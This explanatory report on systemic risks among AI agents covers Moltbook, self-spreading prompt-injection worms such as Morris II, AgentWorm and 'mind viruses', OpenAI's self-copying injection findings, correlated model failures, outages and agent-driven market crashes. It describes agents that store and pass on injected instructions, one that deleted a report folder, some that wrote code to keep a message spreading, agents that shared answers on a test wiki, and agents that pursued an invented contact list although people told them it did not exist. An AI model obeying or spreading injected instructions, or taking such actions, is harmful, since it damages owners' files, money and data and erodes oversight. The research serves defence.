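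Other things changed at the same time, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of each edit, but they suggest that the owner of one website could steer thousands of agents that belonged to other people. Moltbook mostly used this power to reduce spam. An intruder who gained control of the checklist could have sent harmful instructions to every agent at its next check-in.

### An early warning or a performance?

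Li also quotes Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former director of AI, who called Moltbook one of the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen. By contrast, Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots". 10a Labs argue that the security risk is the same either way, because a malicious instruction can harm the agent that reads it whether a person or a model wrote it.

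The posts that made Moltbook famous give little reason to think that agents were forming goals of their own, so Nagli's account of them is closer to the truth. But 10a Labs is right that this does not make the platform safe. If anything, human involvement makes the warning more practical, because a few people with scripts were enough to flood a site that thousands of agents were reading.

Several systemic failures occurred, at least within the platform. A badly configured database exposed every account at once, and repairing it cut off every agent at the same time. False identities distorted what agents saw. Li found that four accounts, apparently under common control, had written 32% of the comments in the first version's dataset, nearly all of them on a single day. De Marzo and colleagues discarded fewer than 1% of posts because they were flooded with spam, but those posts held about half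 of all the comments they had stored. The site also became congested. After the checklist began to call for visits every 30 minutes, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32%.

None of these studies reports a market crash caused by agents, a lasting group of agents that pursued a goal no principal had set, or a malicious instruction that spread from agent to agent and took over their owners' computers.

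This is weak evidence that such failures are unlikely. The researchers read public posts and could not see what agents did afterwards on their owners' machines, so they could have missed a successful attack. Failures also had few ways to spread on Moltbook, because agents rarely answered one another and hardly anyone depended on the site. A 44-hour outage of the agents at a bank or hospital would have done far more harm. Moltbook also had operators who could take the site offline, reset the keys and rewrite the checklist. Nobody could do that for agents that deal with one another across the open internet.

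Agents may also behave differently when they have a reason to cooperate. In June 2026, thousands of agents taking a timed test discovered that they could edit a small public wiki from inside their restricted test environments and began using it to help one another pass. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reports that nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. The notes it left on the wiki still helped the next one because they all faced the same test, whereas agents on Moltbook had no common task.

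## Harmful instructions that spread from agent to agent

Harmful instructions could spread the same way as the agents' notes on the wiki. If a text causes each agent that reads it to pass it on, it can spread like a computer worm to agents its author never contacted.

An instruction must go through three stages to spread from agent to agent. First, an agent reads a text and treats it as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Second, the agent stores the instruction where it will read it again, for example in one of the files that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. Otherwise, the agent loses the instruction when the session ends. Third, the agent passes the instruction on in a message, post, shared file or recommendation to install a skill, and another agent reads it.

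Any of the stages can fail. An agent may refuse the instruction, obey it once and forget it, or keep it for months without passing it on. An agent can also pass on an instruction without carrying out the harmful part, like a person who spreads an illness without symptoms.

Researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit demonstrated an early version of this attack in 2024 and named it Morris II, after the worm that disrupted the internet in 1988. Elgan reports in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* that they tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* explains that the worm's prompt made a model repeat the prompt in its output, which could then reach other agents. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that Morris II targeted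 simple email assistants and never gained lasting control of them. It stopped spreading once an assistant no longer retrieved the infected email.

### Errors and hostility spread differently

Agents can also pass on mistakes that nobody planted. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small inaccuracy can become a false consensus as agents repeat and build on one another's work. If a research agent misreads a sales figure, a second agent may put the wrong number in a forecast, and a third may cite the forecast as confirmation. The error spreads without any instruction to copy it, because the agents' job is to use one another's results.

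Some influences are harder to see. In *Thought Virus*, researchers biased one agent towards a concept by adding seemingly unrelated words to its prompt. The bias weakened as it passed through a network of six agents, but it persisted. Hostile language may also spread, because a model that reads an angry discussion may continue in the same tone.

These differences affect which safeguards work. Checking the sales figure against the original accounts would catch the error, but would not stop an agent from obeying a stranger's instruction. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would let the wrong figure through. Agents may also fail together because they share a model or service, even if nothing has spread between them.

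### When an outbreak grows

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of new infections that each infected individual causes. A simple version for agents is:

reproduction number = new agents reached per day × chance that each one adopts the instruction × days that an agent stays infected

The following numbers are only illustrations.

| Agents reached per day | Chance of adoption | Days infected | Reproduction number |
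|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2% | 7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 7 | 0.35 |

An outbreak dies out if each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average. At an average of 0.6, a hundred infected agents infect about 60 others, which infect about 36 more, and the outbreak ends after roughly 150 new infections. At 1.4, the same hundred lead to about 2,900 new infections in the tenth round alone, if enough agents are left to infect. In this example, the outbreak keeps growing if owners take a week to remove the instruction, but dies out if they take three days. A safeguard that cuts the chance of adoption to 0.5% also stops it, even if owners remove the instruction no faster.

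Averages can be misleading when a few agents have very large audiences. Suppose 99 out of every 100 agents reach five others a day and the other reaches 505, so the average is still ten. With a 2% chance of adoption and three days of infection, an ordinary agent infects 0.3 others and the popular one infects about 30. If every agent is equally likely to catch the instruction, the reproduction number is still 0.6. But if the popular agents also read as many agents as they reach, they receive about half of all contacts, and the reproduction number rises to about 15.

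This second condition did not clearly hold on Moltbook, where most authors never returned to their own discussions and so had little chance to pick up harmful instructions from their audiences. An agent that answers every message it receives would be a more dangerous hub. Protecting a few such agents could prevent more harm than protecting many ordinary ones.

Connections between different kinds of agents can also make an outbreak self-sustaining. Suppose each infected email assistant infects 0.6 other email assistants and 0.5 coding agents, while each infected coding agent infects 0.6 other coding agents and 0.5 email assistants. Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone, but each infected agent causes 1.1 new infections in total. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) works through a similar case in which the combined number is 1.092.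 Isolating agents from outside messages and limiting what they can store reduces it to 0.381. These values are also invented to show the effect.

Nobody appears to have measured the inputs for agents in ordinary use. Experiments have estimated the chance of adoption, but only for particular models and messages. The number of different agents that read a typical agent's output each day is unknown, and so is the time owners take to notice and remove a bad instruction. Without those two numbers, no one can calculate whether the reproduction number in a real ecosystem is above or below 1.

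### AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues tested all three stages on unmodified OpenClaw software in a private network. An infected agent tried to infect another through a web page, a skill or a direct message. They tested each route with three harmful actions and five models, running each combination 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the target stored the instruction, carried it out after a restart and then passed it on during an ordinary conversation.

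The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall, ranging from 40% against Kimi-K2.5 to 84% against MiniMax-M2.5. Skills were the most effective route, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. GLM-5 resisted about 60% of attacks by web page or direct message but only 10% of those that used a skill.

The attacking agent succeeded more often when it could try repeatedly. It could make three attempts, each lasting up to eight exchanges. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate was 54% after one attempt and 78% after all three. A person who tests an agent with one suspicious message could therefore underestimate the risk.

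Agents never removed the instruction once they had stored it. In all 90 trials of a separate test, the instruction was still in the agent's files after five restarts. In chains of up to five further agents, infections spread through skills reached 4.8 agents on average, compared with 3.0 for direct messages. A skill or web page stays the same each time an agent shares it, but an agent writing its own message tends to paraphrase the instruction, which makes it vaguer and less authoritative.

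The tests of OpenClaw's built-in controls, on four of the models, produced the clearest result of the study.

| Control | Stored the instruction | Carried it out | Passed it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Limits on which commands the agent can run | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Isolated sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Limiting commands prevented the immediate harm, but the agents still kept the instruction and passed it on to others that might not have had the same limits. An owner who saw no damage could wrongly conclude that the agent had not been compromised. The sandbox, which does not depend on the model's judgement, worked because it ran the agent's tools in a temporary container and discarded any changes to the agent's configuration at the end of the session.

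Written warnings were much less effective. Zhang and colleagues tested three levels of safety instructions drawn from advice that OpenClaw users share. General caution reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%, and the strictest rules, which told the agent never to change its own files at a stranger's request, reduced it to 37%. When the attack succeeded, the agent had usually read the warning and the harmful instruction in the same file and followed the harmful instruction, which was more specific.

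Few owners seem to use the sandbox, the control that works. Of 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers found on GitHub in April 2026, none turned it on. Most were templates or backups, and people who publish their settings may differ from other users, so the true share of owners who use the sandbox could be higher. The files also predate the stronger isolation in OpenClaw 2.0.

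The flaw also affects Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework. An adapted version of the attack succeeded in 57% of trials on Hermes, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans new skills for dangerous commands and loads their full instructions only when it needs them. The scanner blocked the original attack every time but missed the adapted one.

Zhang and colleagues also project how the instruction would spread among 40,000 agents, assuming that each agent meets five others per round. At that rate, an infected agent would at first cause 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per round, depending on the model. If owners cleaned 5% of infected agents each round, the share of agents carrying the instruction would eventually settle at about 95% or more. If they cleaned half, it would still settle at 37% to 58%.

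The projection depends heavily on the assumption of five contacts per round. With one contact per round and owners cleaning half the infected agents, the outbreak dies out. The model also treats all agents as equally connected and uses success rates from a quiet test channel where the attacking agent had the target's full attention. The researchers acknowledge that real channels are full of other messages, that people might notice a strange request, and that owners customise their agents, all of which would slow the spread.

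### The "mind virus" experiments

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Mind Viruses*, a study from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the Swiss university EPFL. They studied ideas and goals that agents spread by persuading one another in ordinary messages. They used a language model to write and repeatedly improve messages, keeping those that spread best, so their results show how well selected messages can spread rather than how well a typical one would.

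In the first setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and the researchers gave one of them a belief to promote. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the view that AI should dominate humans. A group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that received the whale message set aside the coding project and began designing software to translate whale calls. The message about AI dominance spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

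Some infected agents in the AI dominance trials wrote code to keep the message alive or spread it further. They sent commands to the system that hosted them in only one trial out of 20. Spread was also much weaker when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to persuade the rest.

The second setting resembled a large, loosely connected network. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, so an idea persisted only if an agent had written it into a file. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed chains of up to ten such meetings. The messages often kept spreading but changed along the way. One that began as an argument for American dominance ended as a note that agents depend on the stability of their computing infrastructure. Messages containing a request to be copied word for word changed less.

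The researchers also tested four messages that made agents do something specific, from advertising a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. All four spread steadily from one agent to the next. When the message was stored in the file that OpenClaw-style agents load into their basic instructions, the agent infected the next one in 55% of meetings. When it was stored in another file, the rate was 17%, mostly because the agent never brought the subject up. By the researchers' rule of thumb, a message with a 55% chance of being passed on will tend to reach more and more agents if each infected agent meets at least two others.

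Susceptibility varied greatly between models, and more capable models were not always safer. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to these action messages as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers placed the message in Sonnet's instructions, it refused to follow the message and warned the other agent.

Idle agents with no defined identity were the easiest to infect. Agents with a coding task were harder to infect, but mainly because the infected agent focused on its own task and did not pass the message on.

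A short paragraph in the agent's instructions warning it about self-spreading ideas cut infections to almost zero, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that could overcome the warning. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to delete the message. In the epidemic calculation, the warning therefore lowered both the chance that an agent adopts the message and the time an agent stays infected.

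This seems to contradict AgentWorm, where 37% of attacks succeeded despite the strictest written rules. The two studies tested mostly different models, although both included DeepSeek V3.2, and AgentWorm's attacks came through skills and web pages as well as direct messages. The additional routes cannot explain the whole difference, since 35% of AgentWorm's direct messages succeeded against the strictest rules. The wording may matter, because the mind virus warning described self-spreading ideas in general, while the AgentWorm rules focused on untrusted content and protected files. Neither group tested the other's warning, so an owner cannot assume that a single paragraph will protect every model. Adding the warning takes very little effort, but the sandbox is the safer choice.

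Papadopoulos and colleagues then built a small copy of Moltbook and found that their method no longer produced a successful message. Agents treated posts on a social network as more suspicious than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the message's effect. An agent that adopted the message wrote a weaker version, which failed to infect other agents. The researchers achieved moderate spread only on Gemini 3 Flash, by combining the message with an ordinary malicious program that rewrote the agent's instructions directly.

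The paper concludes that mind viruses, harmful instructions that spread from agent to agent, are a real but currently limited threat, partly because attackers have easier options. On a site like Moltbook, a script can flood the feed without persuading any agent to repeat anything. Mind viruses would be more useful to attackers inside a company where only a few agents deal with outsiders and the ones with access to money or sensitive data can be reached only through several others. A widespread infection could also be hard to remove, because an infected agent can pass the instruction back to one that has been cleaned.

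### OpenAI's self-copying injections

The third set of results comes from OpenAI's own training process. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find weaknesses in its other models by repeatedly attacking them and observing their responses. *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, reported that GPT-Red-style attackers had found injections that make an agent copy them into its own output.

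*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied prompt injections through emails, files, code comments and the workplace messaging service Slack. The email and file examples used internal versions of GPT-5.4-mini, while the Slack example used GPT-5.5. In one simulation, the agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the injection into a file.

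OpenAI had been looking for this behaviour and gave the attacking model the extra goal of making its target repeat the injection where others could read it, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report that quotes the post. The examples show only one agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents infecting one another. They are evidence for the first and third stages of contagion on widely used models, and in the file example the copy also remained for a later reader.

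OpenAI now includes self-copying among the attacks it uses to train new models, and expects those models to resist it better. Earlier results from GPT-Red give some support for this expectation. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained with GPT-Red's attacks, failed one-sixth as often as before on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. But that result does not show how well the model resists attacks that GPT-Red has not generated, and the training does not protect agents that run on other companies' models.

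### What has happened outside the laboratory

The closest real precedent is the malicious skills found on ClawHub. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security reported in *ClawHavoc* that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had examined were malicious, and attributed 335 to one campaign. Most tried to install software that steals passwords and other private data. The same month, another security company, Snyk, reported in *ToxicSkills* that it had examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second directory and confirmed that 76 were malicious. The two counts are not directly comparable because the companies examined different collections and applied different tests.

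Both figures count skills on offer, not the agents that installed them or the people who lost passwords or money. They confirm only that attackers placed working malware where agents and their owners would find it. The attackers needed only ClawHub to distribute the skills, which could reach thousands of users without any agent infecting another, so the epidemic calculation does not apply to them. Matsuoka makes the more general point that a popular skill or shared memory can carry a harmful instruction to a whole population at once.

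AgentWorm shows how the two kinds of spread could combine. In its most successful version, an infected agent recommended a malicious skill to other agents. When Zhang and colleagues studied it, the ClawHub directory automatically scanned skills for malware but did not require anyone to review the code. A skill containing only ordinary-looking written instructions may pass such a scan, as the adapted attack on Hermes did.

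So far, there is no evidence of agents infecting one another in ordinary use. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook's posts and found several attempts to start a self-spreading message, but none that had spread very successfully. OpenAI saw no sign of self-copying injections outside its training and test environments, including in real incidents. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a more elaborate attack, in which a hidden instruction spreads quietly and a later message triggers it everywhere, and found no case that completed every step.

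These searches could have missed some cases, such as an instruction that spreads by email between personal assistants, which would leave no public trace. A worm that caused widespread damage would be harder to miss.

**Evidence grade: observed in a comparable older system.** Computer worms have caused serious damage since 1988, and Matsuoka lists more recent worms in software packages. Agents share the weakness that made such worms possible, which Dark Reading describes as the overlap between data and control. Malicious skills have reached a directory that working agents use, but researchers have produced sustained spread from agent to agent only in experiments.

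## Many agents failing at once through shared models and services

Agents can also fail together without passing anything to one another. If a thousand agents send requests to the same model and its servers go down, all thousand stop. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In a cascade, by contrast, the failure spreads from one agent or service to the next, as when one agent's mistake misleads another or one service's breakdown overloads another. The reliance of many agents on the same model, tool or service is called a monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can ruin a region that grows a single crop.

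### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose each of a thousand agents fails on 1% of days. In every case below, an average of ten agents fail each day, but the number that fail on the worst day depends on what the agents have in common.

| What the agents depend on | Average failures per day | Chance of losing at least 100 | Chance of losing all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 10 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
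| Ten separate services, 100 agents on each | 10 | 9.6% | Practically zero |
| Ten services that share a data centre | 10 | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| One service | 10 | 1% | 1% |

If the agents share nothing, more than 20 of them fail on the same day less than once in 500 days. If they all use one service, they all fail together on one day in 100 and run normally on the rest. An owner who watches only one agent sees it fail on one day in 100 in either case, so no test of that agent would reveal the difference.

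Dividing the agents among ten services makes a fairly bad day more common but nearly eliminates the risk of a total loss. The third row assumes that the data centre fails on 0.1% of days and each service fails by itself on another 0.9%. The data centre accounts for almost all the risk of a total loss, although it causes only a tenth of each service's failures.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term monoculture collapse for agents that run on the same or similar models and fail on the same inputs. In their example, a bank's five fraud-detection agents are all variants of one model, and fraudsters discover a pattern of wording that the model consistently misreads. All five agents approve the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. If each agent missed 10% of frauds independently,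 all five would miss the same fraud once in 100,000 cases, but with identical blind spots they would all miss one in ten.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Agents can fail together even when they use models from different companies, because these models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In a second set of results, covering 349 models and questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

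Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. Errors in the answer key could explain some of these shared mistakes, because every model that correctly answers a wrongly marked question appears to make the same mistake. But such errors are unlikely to explain all of them, since almost every pair of models agreed more than chance would predict.

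*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement: models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weak models can lower the accuracy of any vote, so the gap does not come only from shared errors.

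*The Oracle's Fingerprint* examined forecasts of real events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data made no real difference. For forecasters of equal accuracy, a standard formula converts this into a number of independent opinions:

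independent opinions = number of forecasters ÷ (1 + (number of forecasters − 1) × correlation)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a thousand would be equivalent to only 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2, within the paper's range for human forecasters, are equivalent to 2.1. The comparison probably makes people look more independent than they are, because the human range comes from other research. Some of the correlation also comes from the events rather than the models, since every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something improbable happens.

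How much similarity researchers find also depends on what they measure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of programming competitions, found that AI assistants were making people's code more uniform in style, including the arbitrary use of 42 to start random number generators, while approaches to the problem stayed diverse. But in competitions with more similar entries, scores fell further when the organisers switched from public to hidden test data. The entrants had apparently tuned their programs to the public data in similar ways.

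This outcome can arise without anyone intending it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that each decision-maker may do best by adopting the same accurate algorithm, yet the group can end up worse off than it would with less accurate but independent judgements. *Monoculture Robust Learning* also cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Diversity among models is therefore possible, but ordinary training does not reliably produce it.

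### Errors that move along a chain

Agents in a cascade don't need to share anything except a place in the same sequence. If a task has 100 steps and each is 99% reliable, all of them succeed only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete the task 99% of the time, each step would have to be 99.99% reliable.

This assumes that a single error ruins the result and that nobody corrects it. If a check after each step caught 90% of errors, the chain would succeed about 90% of the time. If it caught only half, the chain would succeed 61% of the time. Monoculture makes cascades worse because a checker that runs on a similar model may accept the errors it should catch. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, by marking shared mistakes as correct.

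Reid and colleagues call such chains cascading reliability failures in their 2025 report. In their example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent mistakes 10,500 units for 105,000, and other agents then order rush deliveries, move workers from other products, and book trucks and warehouses in three states. Like the misread sales figure described earlier, this failure starts with one wrong number, but here every later agent also spends money because of it.

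The example is invented, but some evidence suggests that agents are poor at correcting one another. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report cites Barrak's study of a system in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

A public experiment called AI Village produced a longer cascade in mid-2025. Four agents, including OpenAI's o3 and two Claude models, were organising an event when o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet could not find the list and created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Each agent had spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended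 it. Using models from several companies did not prevent the cascade, perhaps because the file looked equally real to all of them.

### Outages

Shared components have already caused widespread failures in ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, which disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. Each computer crashed because it had installed the update, not because the fault had spread from another computer.

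In October 2025, a fault in address records set off a cascade of failures at Amazon Web Services by making one of its databases unreachable in its northern Virginia region. Amazon restored the database in about three hours, but the system that starts new virtual servers depended on it and had built up a backlog. That system then tried to reconnect with so many machines at once that requests expired before it could finish them. Full recovery took most of the day.

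AI providers suffered several outages in 2026 that affected agents as well as chatbots. On 29 September, the Claude API, which other companies' software uses, began returning errors at about the same time as the coding agent Claude Code and the office agent Cowork. Anthropic brought the first fault under control in 36 minutes, but a second stopped many users from signing in or starting agent sessions (Anthropic, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API*, 2026). Most services recovered within an hour. A similar outage on 28 April lasted 78 minutes (Anthropic, *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API*, 2026).

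Switching to another model from the same provider may not help. A network fault in March raised error rates on both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026).

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September, so even a second provider might not have been enough to keep agents running. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called the simultaneous outages unusual. Duke University's *AI - Confirmed Service Issue* (2026) reports that the university had trouble with both OpenAI and Anthropic services that day. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) quotes a notice from the coding company Cursor that its automations, cloud agents and review agents were all running poorly.

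The three companies gave different explanations. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a 34-minute routing error, Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure issue, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Bell's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI also apologised to customers that rent its computers, without naming them.

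Anthropic is one such customer. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in late November, lists Anthropic and Cursor among the users of a second data centre. The Memphis fault could therefore have disrupted Claude as well as Grok, but neither company has confirmed this. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the outages overlapped by coincidence.

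It is more plausible than it sounds that all three providers failed at the same time by coincidence. If each provider had one-hour outages totaling 1% of the time, unrelated outages at all three would overlap about once every 38 years. At 3%, they would overlap about every 17 months. The timing is strong evidence of a common cause only if the services are normally very reliable.

A shared model can also get worse while remaining available. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company at first struggled to distinguish users' complaints from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. An agent can wait or alert its owner when it receives an error message, but it acts on a slightly worse answer as usual.

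A business decision can also disrupt many agents at once. On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-rate plans to run OpenClaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times higher. Their agents could still run, but many became too expensive for their owners on the same day.

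### Is one shared model easier to fix?

Raghavan has since questioned the case against monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that if every employer used the same hiring algorithm, biased results would be easier to trace and correct than if they came from many algorithms interacting. They also point out that monoculture need not leave more people unemployed, since the number of jobs stays the same and, once one employer has hired the top-ranked candidate, the next can hire the second. They accept that diverse algorithms capture more information, but suggest that a single system combining them could do at least as well, if someone can build it.

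The argument about jobs does not apply to outages, because a vacancy that one applicant loses goes to another, but when a shared model fails, no other agent necessarily takes over the work. The risk from sharing a model depends on how quickly harm grows with the number of agents that fail together. If harm is proportional to that number, one shared model that fails on 0.5% of days is safer than a thousand independent ones that each fail on 1%. If harm grows with the square of that number, because hospitals or suppliers can cover for ten missing agents but not for a thousand, the shared model would have to fail about 90 times less often than each independent one to be equally safe.

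A shared service is easier to repair than software that users run themselves. Anthropic could restore service for every customer from one place, whereas OpenClaw's developers cannot update every copy of their software. But a channel that delivers repairs to everyone can deliver a fault just as fast. CrowdStrike withdrew its bad update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not download the correction, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Sending each update to a small group first reduces this risk, though it delays the full release somewhat. Repairing the software also cannot recover payments that thousands of agents have already sent to the wrong account.

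Agents running on different models can still coordinate by filling in the same forms and following the same communication standards. Using different providers helps more against outages than against mistakes, because the providers' servers are at least partly separate but their models make similar errors. A fixed rule or a check against outside records guards against mistakes better than another model's opinion. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* similarly advises testing agreement between agents instead of trusting it.

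In an open environment, nobody can tell how much protection diversity provides. A company can find out which models its own agents use, but Reid and colleagues note that it cannot see what the rest of the ecosystem relies on. Its agents might use one model while most of its suppliers' agents use another, and an outage at the provider of the suppliers' model would still halt its orders.

**The evidence grade is "observed among AI agents in use" for common-cause failures and "observed in a comparable older system" for cascades.** Outages in 2026 interrupted agents working for many different principals, but the providers did not publish how many agents stopped or what their owners lost. The evidence that different models make the same mistakes comes from tests. Cascades have caused major outages in cloud computing, but the clearest case among AI agents, the search for the invented contact list,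 occurred in an experiment and stayed within one group.

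## Price spirals, crashes and tacit collusion in markets run by agents

Agents in a market affect one another even if they share no model and exchange no messages, because each one responds to the others' prices. If those responses reinforce one another, prices can spiral upward, crash or settle at a level where customers pay too much.

### A book for $23.7 million

In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics book, were listed on Amazon for more than a million dollars. Used copies cost about $35, according to Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon*.

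Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* describes two sellers that used automatic pricing. Profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, to be slightly cheaper, while bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. The biologist Michael Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book and would need to buy a copy elsewhere to fill an order.

Either rule could work on its own. Together, they produced a loop:

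new price = old price × 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ old price × 1.268

Each full round of changes therefore raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a price of $135 passes $23 million after 51 rounds. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Someone at profnath then noticed and cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program lowered its price to $134.97 in response, according to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*.

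Prices in such a spiral rise if the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. If bordeebook had asked only 0.1% more than profnath, both prices would have slowly fallen towards zero. An upper price limit in either program would have stopped the climb.

An absurd price for a book does little harm, because buyers can refuse to pay it. Financial markets are more dangerous, because a falling price can itself make people and programs sell.

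### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US stock indices suddenly fell by 9%. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* puts the loss at more than a trillion dollars within 30 minutes.

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the start of the crash to one large sell order. An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program matched its sales to 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. This increased trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster. The exchange's safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five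 seconds. Buyers returned, and prices soon recovered most of the loss.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared trading records from the day of the crash with those from the previous three days. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. Their programs had therefore taken part in the crash without malfunctioning.

Regulators responded with stronger circuit breakers, rules that automatically slow or halt trading when prices move too far. The main US rule for single stocks, Limit Up-Limit Down, blocks trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. For large stocks, the band is normally 5% either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole stock market when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, again at 13%, and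 for the rest of the day at 20%.

Both rules rely on an exchange that can refuse orders, and agents that trade directly with one another in an open environment have no such exchange.

### What language-model agents change

Most older trading programs react to numbers such as prices and volumes. Language-model agents can also react to news, social media posts and one another's messages, so a false statement may be enough to make them sell.

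In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three recent models a fake headline and several real hoaxes, including a false press release from 2000 that cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold their whole position after reading the headline, and again after reading the Emulex release.

The researchers then simulated a market with 400 agents that made the same decisions. One fake headline crashed the market in every run, because all the agents' sell orders arrived within a single decision cycle. The Limit Up-Limit Down circuit breaker did not pause trading in any of 300 headline runs. In a separate test without a fake headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell turned a 9.2% crash, about the size of the 2010 flash crash, into a 17.3% crash.

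An automatic halt on orders and a fixed limit on losses, each enforced outside the model, removed both effects. None of the 15 published trading-agent designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed included such a halt. A real market would probably have more varied traders, some of whom would buy when the agents sold.

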